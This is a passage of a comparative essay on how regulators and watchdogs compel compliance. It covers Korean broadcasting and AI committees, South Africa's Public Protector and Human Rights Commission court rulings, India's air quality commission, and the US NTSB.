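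Meanwhile, the KMCC has been considering whether to cancel the approval itself. At a meeting on 14 August, two members nominated by the governing party argued that it could, as Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reports in *"취소 가능" vs "대법 판결 기다려야"…YTN 최대주주 행정 처분 방미통위 '이견'*. One of them, Yoon Sung-ok, said that waiting for the Supreme Court would mean giving up the commission's responsibility. The two opposition nominees disagreed. Choi Soo-young pointed out that Eugene had not chosen how many members the KCC had or how they voted. Lee Sang-geun warned that the commission might have to pay damages if it cancelled the approval and a higher court then found the original vote lawful. A fifth member, Ryu Shin-hwan, agreed that the procedure had been defective but wanted more facts, and the meeting ended without a vote.

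Choi's point is strong, because a buyer can check whether it meets the conditions for approval but can hardly make a president and a parliament fill a regulator's seats. However, if a sale cannot be cancelled once the buyer has paid, a government has good reason to push decisions through an incomplete commission quickly. Ko Min-soo, the other member who favoured cancellation, cited a general law that lets an agency cancel a benefit if the public interest outweighs the recipient's loss. That seems a sensible test, but the members still have to agree on how large the public interest and the loss are.

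The August meeting also shows why extra members help. The KMCC's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, recused himself because he had submitted an opinion on cancelling the approval. The discussion went ahead with the remaining five members. Only three of them were from the government's side, so that side presumably needed at least one opposition member to stay.

The commission later agreed to hold a formal hearing on cancellation. After a session on 3 November, the official in charge postponed the next one until after the High Court's ruling, according to Edaily's *YTN 유진이엔티 차기 청문 항소심 이후로…방미통위 “주재자 소관”, 시민단체 반발* (2026). Eugene had asked for a delay, and civic groups objected to it. Edaily's *YTN 노조·우리사주조합, 유진이엔티 청문 참여…방미통위 승인* (2026) reported that the KMCC let YTN's union and employee shareholders take part on 2 December, at its 54th full meeting of the year. The commission has met often since it gained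 a quorum.

### The national AI committee

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for a national AI committee chaired by the president. As first enacted, the Act allowed up to 45 members and required a majority to be outside experts, with ministers and other senior officials making up the rest. The president appoints the experts, and neither the Assembly nor the opposition has a share of the appointments. A party therefore cannot stall the committee by withholding nominees, but the president chooses most of the members.

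The committee coordinates policy and does not regulate companies. It approves the national AI plan and can recommend changes to ministries and other state bodies. If it recommends improving a law or practice, the head of the body must draw up a plan in response, but the committee cannot fine anyone or order a system off the market. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate AI companies, order them to correct violations and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The ministry also promotes the industry, and the president can dismiss its minister at will.

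## Binding remedies and recommendations in South Africa

South Korea's national AI committee can recommend changes to a ministry but cannot order them. South Africa's 1996 constitution created one watchdog that can order changes and another that can only recommend them. The Public Protector investigates misconduct in government, while the South African Human Rights Commission (SAHRC) investigates human rights violations by anybody, including private companies and landowners. The constitution guarantees both bodies' independence in the same words and obliges other state organs to assist and protect them. Both can summon witnesses and enter premises.

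After an investigation, the Public Protector may "take appropriate remedial action", while the commission may "take steps to secure appropriate redress". The Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, has held that the first phrase allows binding directions and the second does not. But state organs have often failed to carry out even the Public Protector's binding directions. By March 2023, seven years after the court's ruling, they had fully implemented only three of the 109 reports the office was tracking, according to Public Protector South Africa's *2022/2023 Annual Report*.

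### The Nkandla ruling

In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then the Public Protector, reported on building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. The state was supposed to pay only for security there, but it had also paid for a visitors' centre, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure, a chicken run and a swimming pool. Madonsela told Zuma to work out the reasonable cost of these features, with help from the Treasury and the police, and to pay a reasonable share of it. He also had to reprimand the ministers involved and report to the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, within 14 days.

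Zuma replied to the Assembly on time but paid nothing. His police minister wrote a report that classified the disputed features as security measures. The Assembly endorsed the report and passed a resolution absolving Zuma. Two opposition parties, the Economic Freedom Fighters and the Democratic Alliance, sued. Eight days before the hearing, Zuma offered to pay, and on the day of the hearing he also agreed to reprimand the ministers. By then he no longer disputed that Madonsela's remedy was binding, though apparently only in this case.

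The Constitutional Court of South Africa decided the general question anyway in *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2016), and all eleven judges ruled against Zuma and the Assembly.

In an earlier dispute about the public broadcaster, a lower court had held that a state organ could reject the Public Protector's findings if it had a rational basis. Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng, who wrote the 2016 judgment, objected that this seemed to let the people under investigation decide whether their own refusal was rational. He held that only a court can release someone from a binding decision, and that an official who disregards one acts illegally, whatever doubts they have about its fairness or lawfulness.

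Mogoeng also reasoned that the constitution's requirement for the Public Protector to be independent, impartial and effective would make little sense if the people she investigated could ignore the result, because "very few culprits, if any at all" would then comply. Most South Africans cannot afford to sue the government, so a complaint to the Public Protector may be their only practical remedy. The Assembly had argued that the statute governing the office weakened the Public Protector's power, but Mogoeng replied that a statute cannot limit a power granted by the constitution.

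The Public Protector's remedies bind only where that is appropriate and practicable, and sometimes mediation, advice or a referral to prosecutors is enough. The recipient of a report has to judge from its nature, context and language whether it contains an order. Madonsela's report was fairly easy to classify, because she named five features and told one person what to do about them. The office now also sorts its reports into types. Of the 80 it issued in 2022/23, 39 contained binding remedial action, four were "advisory reports" with non-binding recommendations, and most of the others found no wrongdoing.

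The court accepted that Zuma could doubt the report and ask a minister to check it, as long as he then took his objections to a court, which he never did. The judges ordered the Treasury to determine the sum within 60 days and Zuma to pay it personally. Madonsela's direction had been binding from the start, but she could not penalise Zuma for ignoring it, so enforcing it took two years and a lawsuit by two political parties.

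### The borehole at Doornhoek

The Human Rights Commission's test case was about access to water on Doornhoek, a farm in Mpumalanga province. A company called Agro Data bought the farm in June 2015, when other people were already living there. About a year later it told them they could no longer use the farm's borehole. In May 2018 William Mosotho complained to the commission on behalf of his elderly father and other residents.

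The commission found that the previous owner had let the residents use the borehole. It concluded that the company and its sole member, Francois Boshoff, had violated the residents' rights to water and dignity. It directed the owners to restore the supply within seven days, hand over information about groundwater levels and costs within 14 days, and start talks on sharing the water within 30 days. When the commission visited in 2019 and 2020, the owners had not complied.

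The commission then asked the High Court to declare its directives binding, both in general and in this case. The owners replied that the commission could not give automatic orders to private individuals. They said that more than 100 people lived on the farm, some of them unlawfully, and that the residents could get water from the river and the municipality.

In March 2022 the High Court refused to declare that all the commission's directives were binding, but held that the ones about talks and information were, because they were steps towards redress. The court also held that the commission had no power to order the owners to restore the water, since supplying water is the municipality's job and the law protecting people who live on farms does not oblige an owner to provide it, especially for free. The judge called the commission "an educator, transformer and empowerer", not a punisher,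 according to GroundUp's *Constitutional Court rules Human Rights Commission cannot issue binding directives*. She also thought the Public Protector ranked above the commission, partly because the constitution lists that office first and makes its holder harder to appoint and remove.

The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this ranking in 2024 but held that none of the commission's directives could bind anyone, because its statute only requires it to "assist" people in securing redress.

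The Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court, unanimously agreed on 22 April 2026 in *South African Human Rights Commission v Agro Data CC and Another* (2026). The owners took no part in either appeal. AfriForum, an Afrikaner rights group, argued against the commission as a friend of the court, and two legal organisations argued for it.

### Cooperative and coercive control

Acting Justice Caroline Nicholls, who wrote the judgment, examined the words "take steps to secure". A step is a stage in a process, and to secure something is to obtain it. The commission can therefore help people obtain a remedy, but another body has to provide it. The constitution uses more direct verbs for bodies that provide remedies themselves. The Public Protector "takes" remedial action, while courts "make" orders and "grant" relief.

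Nicholls found the same pattern in the commission's statute, which lets it mediate, sue in its own name, pay for a complainant's lawsuit or send the complainant to another forum. She reasoned that the commission would not need these powers if it could impose a remedy itself. This is one of her weaker arguments, because the Public Protector can also mediate and refer complaints elsewhere, yet can still impose binding remedies.

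The drafting history is better evidence, because the drafters had clearly considered stronger enforcement and left it out. Under the interim constitution, which preceded the 1996 one, the commission was already to "assist" complainants. In May 1995 a committee working on the final text recorded agreement that the commission "should not have adjudicative powers". Most submissions opposed a separate tribunal to enforce human rights claims. The African National Congress thought one might become necessary over time but did not want it in the constitution. When parliament replaced the commission's statute in 2013, it largely kept the interim constitution's wording on complaints.

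Nicholls described the commission's influence as cooperative control, a term she took from the legal scholar Linda Reif. A body with cooperative control uses advice, persuasion and dialogue to change behaviour, whereas one with coercive control imposes its decision unilaterally. The commission can compel people to give evidence, but the court held that these inquiry powers only help it establish the facts and do not imply a power to order a remedy.

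The commission relied heavily on the Nkandla ruling, which it read as a general rule that nobody may ignore a decision with a constitutional basis. Nicholls replied that the 2016 court had interpreted one phrase about one office. A recommendation can have legal status, and officials may have to consider it, without being obliged to obey it. At the hearing, the commission's lawyers retreated to arguing that only some of its recommendations were binding, but could not say how to tell which.

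The two judgments are in some tension. Mogoeng relied a good deal on the constitutional requirement that the Public Protector be independent and effective, and the same clause covers the commission. Nicholls wanted clear words granting a binding power and also expected penalties for disobedience, but the Public Protector's power carried no such penalty in 2016. However, the commission's remit covered private people as well as the state, and any human right, so a binding power would have been much broader for the commission than for the Public Protector.

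Nicholls also showed that legislatures can grant such powers expressly. South Africa's parliament did so for the Auditor-General, who audits public spending, by amending the Public Audit Act in 2018. Uganda's constitution lets its human rights commission order compensation, and Britain's equality commission can serve notices on people who have broken equality law. But Nicholls held that a regulation cannot create a power that the constitution and the statute do not grant, even though the South African commission's 2007 complaints procedure, since replaced, described the commission's findings as "final and binding". Anyone reviving the institutions in South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy would be wise to put any binding powers in the statute.

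### When somebody ignores the commission

The commission can still recommend a remedy, but if the recipient declines, the commission cannot ask a court to enforce the recommendation itself. Either the commission or the complainant, with the commission's support, has to sue over the original facts and prove that the complainant is entitled to a remedy. The commission's report will usually supply much of the evidence.

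Someone who objects to a binding remedy has to sue, whereas someone who objects to the commission's recommendation can wait to be sued, which may never happen. At Doornhoek, the commission would have to prove that the owners owed the residents water from the borehole, and the High Court doubted that they did.

The commission had told the Supreme Court of Appeal that it could not afford to litigate every complaint, and that vulnerable people would have no redress if others could ignore its directives. The Constitutional Court did not directly answer the argument about money. Nicholls wrote that several institutions work together to provide redress, and that the commission's role is to help people reach the right one. She called the commission "far from toothless", citing its investigations, its support for litigation and its influence on officials and public debate.

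This shows that the residents have a route to a remedy, but not who will pay for it. But the court had to decide what the law meant, and could not give the commission a power merely because the alternative was expensive. Parliament could increase the commission's budget. It could also grant the commission a binding power by statute, because the constitution allows legislation to add to its powers.

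The day after the judgment, the SAHRC (2026) repeated its concern that going to court whenever somebody refuses to comply would delay remedies, raise costs and strain its own resources and the courts'. It promised to litigate "where necessary", but it handles thousands of enquiries and complaints a year and will have to choose which cases to take to court. A landowner who expects not to be sued has less reason to comply. Nearly ten years after the owners closed the borehole to the residents, the litigation had not produced an order to restore the water. The High Court's ruling on talks and information presumably still stands, because only the commission appealed.

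### How often state organs comply

Three years after the Nkandla ruling, Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, publicly named government institutions that had not carried out her remedies. She said their failure to do so made a constitutional institution toothless, according to SAnews' *Public Protector calls on departments to implement remedial actions* (2019).

The usual figure for 2022/23 is that state organs implemented 2 percent of remedial action. It comes from these counts in the office's annual report:

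| Status | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Partially implemented | 24 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 107 |
| Not implemented | 55 | 56 | 63 | 68 | 242 |
| Under judicial review | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 89 | 95 | 104 | 109 | 397 |

The 2 percent is 8 divided by 397, but the 397 includes some reports more than once. The office seems to have added up the number of reports it was tracking in each quarter, so a report that stayed open all year appears four times.

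This also explains why parliament heard a different figure in May 2023. Officials told a committee that state organs had fully implemented 3 percent, partially implemented 26 percent and not implemented 62 percent, with 9 percent under review, according to TimesLIVE's *Only 3% of public protector's remedial actions implemented by state organs*. These percentages exactly match the fourth-quarter column, so the 3 percent is the position at the end of the year, and the 2 percent is a kind of average over the year. The year-end figure is more useful, though it represents only three reports.

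Public Protector South Africa's "not implemented" category can include state organs that are slowly complying, preparing a challenge or doing nothing, so TimesLIVE's description of the 62 percent as "ignored" is too strong. The office's *SCOPA Presentation* (2023), a set of slides about Gauteng province, puts a report on irregular appointments in the city of Tshwane in this category, although the city had hired a lawyer, was waiting for a court date and said that it intended to seek judicial review.

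The figures also cover a small and probably difficult part of the office's work. The office finalised 5,233 cases in 2022/23, and fewer than 1% ended in a report with binding remedial action. State organs willing to fix a problem could often do so earlier, through negotiation. It would therefore be unfair to compare the rate directly with the acceptance rate for non-binding recommendations from a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board.

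Implementation then rose to 29 percent in 2023/24 and 39 percent by 31 March 2025, according to the deputy justice minister, Andries Nel, quoted in Ndlela's *Justice Department wants Public Protector compliance upped to 50%*. BusinessTech's undated article *Public Protector raises red flags* gives the office's own figure as 38 percent. The government's target is at least 50 percent.

The jump from 2 to 29 percent could be mostly a change of definition if the later figures include partial implementation, because fully and partially implemented reports together already made up 29 percent of the total in 2022/23. Nel and the current Public Protector, Kholeka Gcaleka, both present the jump as a real improvement, and they may well be right. But neither defined "implemented" or gave the number of reports behind the percentages.

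### What officials credit for the rise

Gcaleka mainly credits earlier contact with the people involved. Her investigators now talk regularly to complainants and to those the office is likely to find against, so that the remedy is "something both parties have worked on", as she told editors in *Public Protector highlights ‘good work’ by the media in assisting its investigations*. Nel hopes to reach the 50 percent target in much the same way, and by talking regularly with the executive.

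These are the methods of cooperative control, though the office using them also has coercive power. The two probably work well together, because a department has more reason to negotiate if the alternative is a binding order. However, a department that helps write its own remedy may get a milder one, which would raise the implementation rate even if complainants got less.

The office has also put more effort into following up. By May 2023 it had set up a special unit to chase state organs about outstanding remedies, though Gcaleka said in Business Report's *Public Protector concerned that only 2% of her office’s remedial actions* that its enforcement unit lacked the capacity she hoped for. The office sent quarterly reports to the Speaker of the National Assembly, who asked the deputy president to get ministers to act. In Gauteng, the premier's office held monthly meetings where departments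 reported on their progress. The annual report praises Gauteng for implementing the most remedies of any province, but only three reports were fully implemented in the whole country.

Gcaleka has also proposed a change in the law that would make it contempt to intentionally disregard binding remedial action, unless the state organ has applied for judicial review and obtained an interdict, a court order suspending the remedy in the meantime. She is looking into administrative penalties too, but fines have little effect on state organs, so the threat of contempt would probably work better if it applied to the officials responsible. In October 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa was still urging state bodies to carry out the office's remedies, according to Engineering News' *Ramaphosa calls for implementation of Public Protector remedial actions*.

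### Court challenges and the removal of Busisiwe Mkhwebane

A binding remedy gives its recipient a strong reason to sue. By Gcaleka's count, state organs and others challenged 24 of the office's reports in 2019/20. The number then fell to five, rose to ten, and fell again to three in 2022/23 and four in 2023/24. There had been only one in 2024/25 when she spoke. (The ten reports under review at the end of 2022/23 must therefore include challenges from earlier years.)

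Gcaleka attributes the decline to better reports that apply the law more strictly. This is plausible, but the largest drop came in 2020/21, when Mkhwebane was still in charge. The figures also do not show how many challenges succeeded. In the annual report, Gcaleka wrote that nobody wins when a court sets a report aside, since public money has paid for both the investigation and the lawsuit.

Mkhwebane's best-known defeat shows why officials with binding powers need to know the limits of those powers. In a 2017 report on an apartheid-era bank bailout, she directed the chair of a parliamentary committee to start a process to change the Reserve Bank's constitutional mandate. A recommendation to do so would have been unusual, but parliament could have declined it. The direction was binding, so the bank had to go to court, which set the direction aside within months. In 2019 the Constitutional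 Court found that she had not been honest about her investigation and upheld an order that she personally pay 15 percent of the bank's costs in a related case.

Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane on 9 June 2022, and Gcaleka, then her deputy, took over. Mkhwebane had recently begun investigating Ramaphosa, and her supporters saw the suspension as retaliation, but the Constitutional Court later upheld it. A parliamentary committee meanwhile held an inquiry into whether to remove her, the first of its kind. The constitution allows removal only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and requires a two-thirds vote of the National Assembly. In September 2023 the Assembly voted by 318 to 42 to remove her for misconduct and incompetence.

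This demanding form of for-cause removal makes it hard for a government to remove a Public Protector who embarrasses it, but also slow to remove one who misuses the power. The vote came only about a month before Mkhwebane's seven-year term ended.

The process was expensive for the office too. Its spending rose by R47 million in 2022/23, to R390 million, including R30 million in legal expenses and R1.2 million in travel and accommodation for the inquiry. Staff had to testify and search for records, which delayed other work. By July 2023 the office also owed R6.3 million under court orders to pay opponents' costs. The justice department contributed an extra R20 million for the inquiry. Gcaleka wrote that relying on such top-ups undermines the office's independence, since the Public Protector may have to investigate the department.

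## India's air quality commission and its power over state governments

South Africa's Human Rights Commission lost its case partly because no law expressly let it give orders. India's parliament expressly gave that power to the Commission for Air Quality Management, which fights air pollution in and around Delhi. The Parliament of India's *The Commission for Air Quality Management in National Capital Region* (2021) lets the Commission "issue directions in writing to any person, officer or any authority" and requires the recipient to comply. If a direction conflicts with an order from the government of Delhi, Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan or Uttar Pradesh, the Commission's direction prevails.

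Every autumn, farmers in Punjab and Haryana burn the stubble left after the rice harvest, and the smoke drifts into Delhi. Delhi's government has no authority over those farmers, so the city has good reason to want a body like the Commission. But in September 2024, Supreme Court judges told the Commission that there had been "total non-compliance" with the Act, three years after it was passed.

### Seats for the governments it directs

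The Act provides for 21 members:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Full-time chair, with long experience in pollution control or administration | 1 |
| Senior officials of Delhi, Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh | 5 |
| Serving or former central government officials, including the member-secretary | 4 |
| Full-time independent technical members | 3 |
| Technical members from the Central Pollution Control Board and the space agency | 2 |
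| Non-governmental organisations that work on air pollution | 3 |
| Stakeholders from sectors such as agriculture, industry, transport or construction | 3 |

Serving or former staff of governments and their agencies fill at least 11 of these seats. State officials on the Commission can warn it that an order is impossible to carry out, and they cannot later complain that nobody consulted them. They hold five of the 21 votes, which is too few to block a decision.

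But each of the five members heads either the civil service or the environment department of Delhi or a state. If a government department disobeys a direction, the Act treats its head as personally guilty of an offence, and only the Commission or an officer it authorises can start the prosecution. A state's environment secretary could therefore vote on their own prosecution. The Act does not require members to withdraw in such cases.

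The sub-committee responsible for enforcement is weighted more heavily towards the five governments. The Commission's chair leads it, and the Act gives each government three of the other 15 places, for a senior official, a representative of the pollution control board and a police officer. The Commission can add more members by regulation. The Commission needs these members' cooperation because their staff would carry out most of its orders, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own governments are obeying.

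The Act sets no quorum and provides that a vacant seat does not invalidate a decision. A state therefore can't stop the Commission from acting by keeping its official away from meetings, and a lawsuit like the Korean ones over how many members voted would be hard to win.

### Strong towards the states, weak towards the centre

The Commission can close a factory or cut off its electricity and water. Its officers can enter premises, test equipment, search buildings and seize documents. Anyone who disobeys a direction risks up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000), or both. A head of department can avoid punishment by proving they did not know of the offence or took all due care to prevent it. Farmers who burn stubble are exempt from these penalties, but the Commission can charge them "environmental compensation" at a rate the central government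 sets. A state that objects to a direction can appeal to the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court.

The Commission is not an independent regulator, however. The central government appoints the chair and the other full-time members for renewable three-year terms. Four ministers and the cabinet secretary normally recommend candidates, but the government can skip that step if it picks a serving official as chair. It can remove members only for cause, though the causes include abusing their position in a way that makes their staying "prejudicial to the public interest".

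The Commission must also obey any "general or specific directions" from the central government. The Indian Act does not exclude any subject from these directions, whereas Ireland's minister may not direct the AI Office about fines. The central government also sets the Commission's funding, supplies its staff and must approve its regulations. The Commission would find it very difficult to act against a central ministry, or against a state that the central government wanted to spare.

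### The 1996 ruling on injunctions

An older Indian body, the National Commission for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, had almost the opposite combination of powers. It investigated the treatment of groups that have long suffered discrimination, including the castes once called "untouchable". Article 338 of the constitution gave it the powers of a civil court to summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and demand documents.

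In 1993 the National Commission for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes told the state-owned Indian Overseas Bank to halt a round of promotions while it investigated a complaint from employees from these groups. The employees' association later asked the courts to make the bank obey. In *All India Indian Overseas Bank SC and ST Employees' Welfare Association v. Union of India* (1996), the Supreme Court refused. It held that the constitution gave the commission a civil court's procedural powers only so that it could investigate. Civil courts can also grant injunctions (orders to do something or to stop doing it), but the judges would not infer that power from the power to gather evidence.

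The South African judges reasoned in much the same way about South Africa's Human Rights Commission thirty years later. The Indian commission could still recommend a remedy, and if the central government rejected a recommendation addressed to it, it had to give parliament its reasons.

The air quality Act avoids this problem by expressly granting the power to give orders, but it does not expressly let the Commission summon witnesses. The Commission can close a factory, yet it has no clear way to make a state official explain under oath why nobody inspected the factory for years. In practice, the Supreme Court has summoned officials itself, in a lawsuit about Delhi's air that began in 1985.

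### The Supreme Court's criticism in 2024

The Commission has used its power to issue directions. *CAQM (Commission for Air Quality Management)*, a list kept by Delhi's pollution control committee (DPCC), shows that the Commission had issued Direction No. 46, on schools and colleges, by December 2021. By January 2026 it had issued 95 directions, according to *SC says CAQM silent on key AQI concerns in Delhi*.

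The Supreme Court judges complained specifically that the Commission did not make sure anyone followed its directions. Its three sub-committees each met only once every three months, according to SCC Online's *Supreme Court criticizes Commission for Air Quality Management* (2024). The phrase "total non-compliance", which Oneindia quotes from the hearing on 27 September 2024, was an exaggeration if the judges meant that the Commission had ignored the Act completely.

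On 3 October, the judges learned that only five of the 11 members of the enforcement sub-committee had attended its last meeting, in late August, ThePrint reported. The Act calls for 16 members. Those who attended did not discuss whether anyone was carrying out the directions, and the Commission had not started any prosecutions. The court found "no effort" by the Commission to secure implementation of its directions, according to The Pioneer's *SC slams Commission for Air quality management* (2024). Officials had opened some police cases for disobeying a public servant's order, but the judges called this the "softest provision" available, Deccan Herald (2024) reported.

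On 16 October the court ordered the Commission to take penal action against state officers and summoned Haryana's chief secretary, Business Standard reported. The Commission then sent notices asking officials in Punjab and Haryana why it should not act against them. It also authorised district heads to bring complaints against officials who let the burning continue, though district heads work for the same state governments as those officials.

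Scroll's *Law to curb air pollution made ‘toothless’ by Centre, says SC* reports that the judges also blamed the central government for passing the Act without the machinery to enforce it. Three years later, the government's lawyer was still promising guidelines for the penalty on stubble burning.

In November 2024 the court again found Punjab and Haryana reluctant to use the Act's penalties. It also criticised the Commission for delaying the strictest stages of its emergency plan, a set of restrictions that tighten as the air gets worse. SCC Online reported that the Commission had waited to see whether the air would improve, although a 2018 court order required it to act in advance.

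### The orders of January and February 2026

The Supreme Court's next major criticism was about delay. On 17 December 2025 the court told the Commission that long-term planning was urgent, and the Commission met on 2 January. At the hearing on 6 January, the Commission asked for two more months to study traffic congestion and a pollution charge on commercial vehicles entering Delhi. Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi refused, according to Hindustan Times' *SC raps CAQM’s ‘failure’, tells it to identify sources of bad air*.

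The judges were more concerned that the Commission could not say what was causing the pollution, and called this a "complete failure of duty". Published estimates of transport's share ranged from 12 to 41 percent. The court gave the Commission two weeks to consult experts and publish a report on the main causes.

The Commission's expert group met four times in a week and reviewed a decade of studies. *Supreme Court reviews CAQM's scientific roadmap on Delhi-NCR air pollution* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the group found the studies disagreed because they used outdated data and different assumptions. The Commission proposed mapping emissions across the whole region in 500-metre squares. The proposal was sensible, but it also shows the limits of what a court deadline can achieve. *Nearly 40% Of NCR's PM2.5 Pollution Linked To Burning* (Gupta, 2026) reports that four research institutions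 are still working on a new study of pollution sources, which they expect to publish in 2027.

The Commission also proposed 15 long-term measures. Down To Earth criticised its plans for lacking firm dates and including little about existing coal power plants, although the plans mention a restriction on new plants within 300 kilometres of Delhi.

The court then ordered the governments to submit action plans for the measures. Asia News Network's *Supreme Court directs Delhi, NCR States to submit plans for long-term measures* (2026) reports that Delhi also had to plan how to spend the money from the charge on commercial vehicles. In the January order and another in February, the court told the governments to send plans rather than objections.

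The measures therefore reached the states as recommendations backed by a court order, even though the Commission could have issued binding directions itself. It may have expected the states to take the court more seriously. Long-term measures also tend to be expensive, and the Commission has no money to give the states for them.

### The position in late 2026

In November the court was still unhappy, calling temporary restrictions on vehicles and construction "old, tried and failed" (Singh, 2026, *Stopgap Pollution Curbs Have Failed*). It gave Delhi, Uttar Pradesh, Haryana and Rajasthan two weeks to report how many vehicles they had inspected, fined and turned away. They also had to respond to the Commission's recommendations, according to Mint's *Delhi-NCR air pollution*.

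The central government then directly ordered the immediate sealing of 191 industrial units that had not installed pollution controls, and wanted to hold officials accountable, according to The New Indian Express's *Centre orders sealing of 191 polluting industries, seeks accountability of officials* (2026).

On 22 November the Commission published its first report card on the governments' 2026 action plans, covering progress up to the end of October. It rated 76 of 165 tasks unsatisfactory and 37 satisfactory, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). A task is satisfactory only if the government has already met the target for the whole year, so a government exactly on schedule after ten months would have received the middle grade. Anything below 75 percent of the target is unsatisfactory, so a government with that grade was behind schedule. Because the card measures progress towards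 yearly targets, it is not comparable with the Public Protector's three fully implemented reports out of 109.

The governments rank differently depending on the measure. Jagran put Uttar Pradesh first and Delhi last for overall progress, but Delhi had met nine of its 22 targets and was ahead of its neighbours on several measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi falls short on key pollution control steps* (2026).

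The next day the Supreme Court asked why the neighbouring states were "passively participating". It told their advocates general, the states' most senior lawyers, to attend and demanded sworn statements of what the states had done, as Saxena (2026) reports in *We Want Only BS6 Vehicles In Delhi*.

### Why the states did not comply

The seats for state officials could explain why the Commission was so lenient with the states. This explanation fits the enforcement sub-committee fairly well, because state officials dominate it and it had stopped asking about enforcement. It fits the full Commission less well, because the five state officials could not prevent it from issuing 95 directions, and the other members could have taken up enforcement without the sub-committee.

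There is better evidence that the Commission was reluctant to prosecute officials. It had the power for three years, did not use it, and sent notices only under pressure from the Supreme Court. Its reluctance is understandable, because it relies on the same officials to carry out its next order. Members of one national civil service also hold many senior posts in the states and the central government, so a chair who came from it might have to prosecute former colleagues. The Act has no mild penalty for officials either, since even a fine requires a criminal conviction, which is a drastic response to a missed target.

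However, fear of prosecution would not have solved everything. The governments were supposed to build 421 "green" crematoriums in 2026 and had built none by the end of October, according to DNA's *CAQM Report Card 2026* (2026). With all four governments failing, the more likely causes are a lack of money, poor planning or a bad target.

Vacancies could explain why even a willing government fails to comply. In May 2025 the Supreme Court complained that more than half the posts at Delhi's pollution control committee were empty. An order to inspect factories is not worth much if there are no inspectors. But the inspection figures do not follow the pattern one would expect:

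| Government | Industrial inspections by 31 October 2026 | Target for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 1,609 | 979 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 730 | 3,789 |
| Haryana | 177 | 3,865 |
| Rajasthan | 68 | 2,974 |

Delhi carried out more inspections than the other three combined, despite being short of staff the year before. It may have filled many posts since, and the others may have had worse shortages. But Haryana completed less than 5 percent of its inspections and installed none of its 23 planned air monitoring stations, which looks more like a lack of effort than a shortage of inspectors.

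The Commission's lawyer, Aishwarya Bhati, told the court in November 2026 that the authorities had made earnest efforts but that pollution is "primarily nature". Weather does matter a great deal, because winter air often traps smoke and exhaust over the city. But it doesn't explain missed committee meetings or factory inspections.

I think reluctance to prosecute best explains the failures of 2024, while money and staffing matter most for the larger projects of 2026.

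### Compliance and air quality

Delhi's air has improved somewhat. Its air quality index (higher is worse) averaged 179 from January to November 2026, down from 187 in the same months of 2025 and 201 in 2024. The average concentration of fine particles fell from 85 to 77 micrograms per cubic metre in a year. Delhi's environment minister, Manjinder Singh Sirsa, gave these figures in Outlook India's *Environment Minister Sirsa Hails Cleanest November In A Decade* (2026). The concentration is still nearly double India's annual limit of 40.

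Delhi also added 20 monitoring stations in 2026, which could have changed the average. Sirsa replied that the old and new networks gave almost the same result, 255 and 254, but his comparison covers only 13 days in November.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the Commission. Sirsa credits enforcement, including turning back 42,651 older vehicles at Delhi's borders. Tarun Pithode, the Commission's member-secretary, credits the state governments' measures for part of the fall in pollution that autumn. The Supreme Court thought the wind had kept November's air out of the "severe" category and called this a "stroke of good luck", according to Saxena.

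Stubble fires have fallen considerably, which is probably the best sign that government action has had some effect. But the court noted that vehicles were a growing concern. The Commission attributes 23 percent of the region's winter pollution to them, more than to any other single source, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks answers from Delhi, three states on vehicle pollution control measures* (2026).

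The air improved in a year when the governments missed most of their targets, so air quality does not track compliance. Some of the targets could hardly have affected the air, because a new monitoring station counts as full compliance even though it only measures pollution.

For 2027 the Commission has told the governments to cut average annual pollution by at least 15 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Delhi Air Quality Hits Severe Category As Pollution Levels Soar High*. They must prepare plans for each state, district and city. Residents care more about this target than about a count of sweeping machines, but it will be harder to enforce against an official because pollution also depends on the weather. A government could do everything it had promised and still miss the target in a winter with little wind, or meet it only because the winter was windy.

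## The US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has almost the opposite powers to India's air quality commission. It can take sworn testimony, inspect records and test wreckage, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a company to change anything. After determining the cause of an accident, it sends recommendations to the organisations that could prevent another.

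Congress created the board in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The department writes safety rules and, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs air traffic control, so an investigation may well find the department partly to blame. The board's members vote only on the most important cases. In 2025 they adopted 18 reports, and the staff issued another 1,418 on their behalf.

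### Reserved technical seats

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization*, the president must also choose at least three for their technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors (how people interact with machines), transport safety or transport regulation.

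None of the American or British proposals for an AI regulator guarantees technical experts a majority, as the NTSB's rules do. The NTSB's guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because "transport regulation" can cover a lawyer who has worked on transport bills, and only the president and the Senate judge whether a nominee qualifies. A former member wrote in Aviation Week that presidents basically appoint two types of people, those with excellent transport credentials and those with excellent political connections.

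The board had three members in December 2026. John DeLeeuw had been an airline captain and had run safety at American Airlines. Thomas Chapman had been a lawyer for a Senate aviation subcommittee, and Jennifer Homendy, the chair, had worked for many years on the staff of a House transport committee. Experience of Congress is useful on a board that has to persuade legislators and regulators, but most people would expect a different background for a technical seat.

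The statute does not limit industry ties for ordinary members. But after a major air accident, the NTSB can set up a special board of inquiry that includes two members of the public appointed by the president. These two may not have a financial interest in any aviation company involved in the accident.

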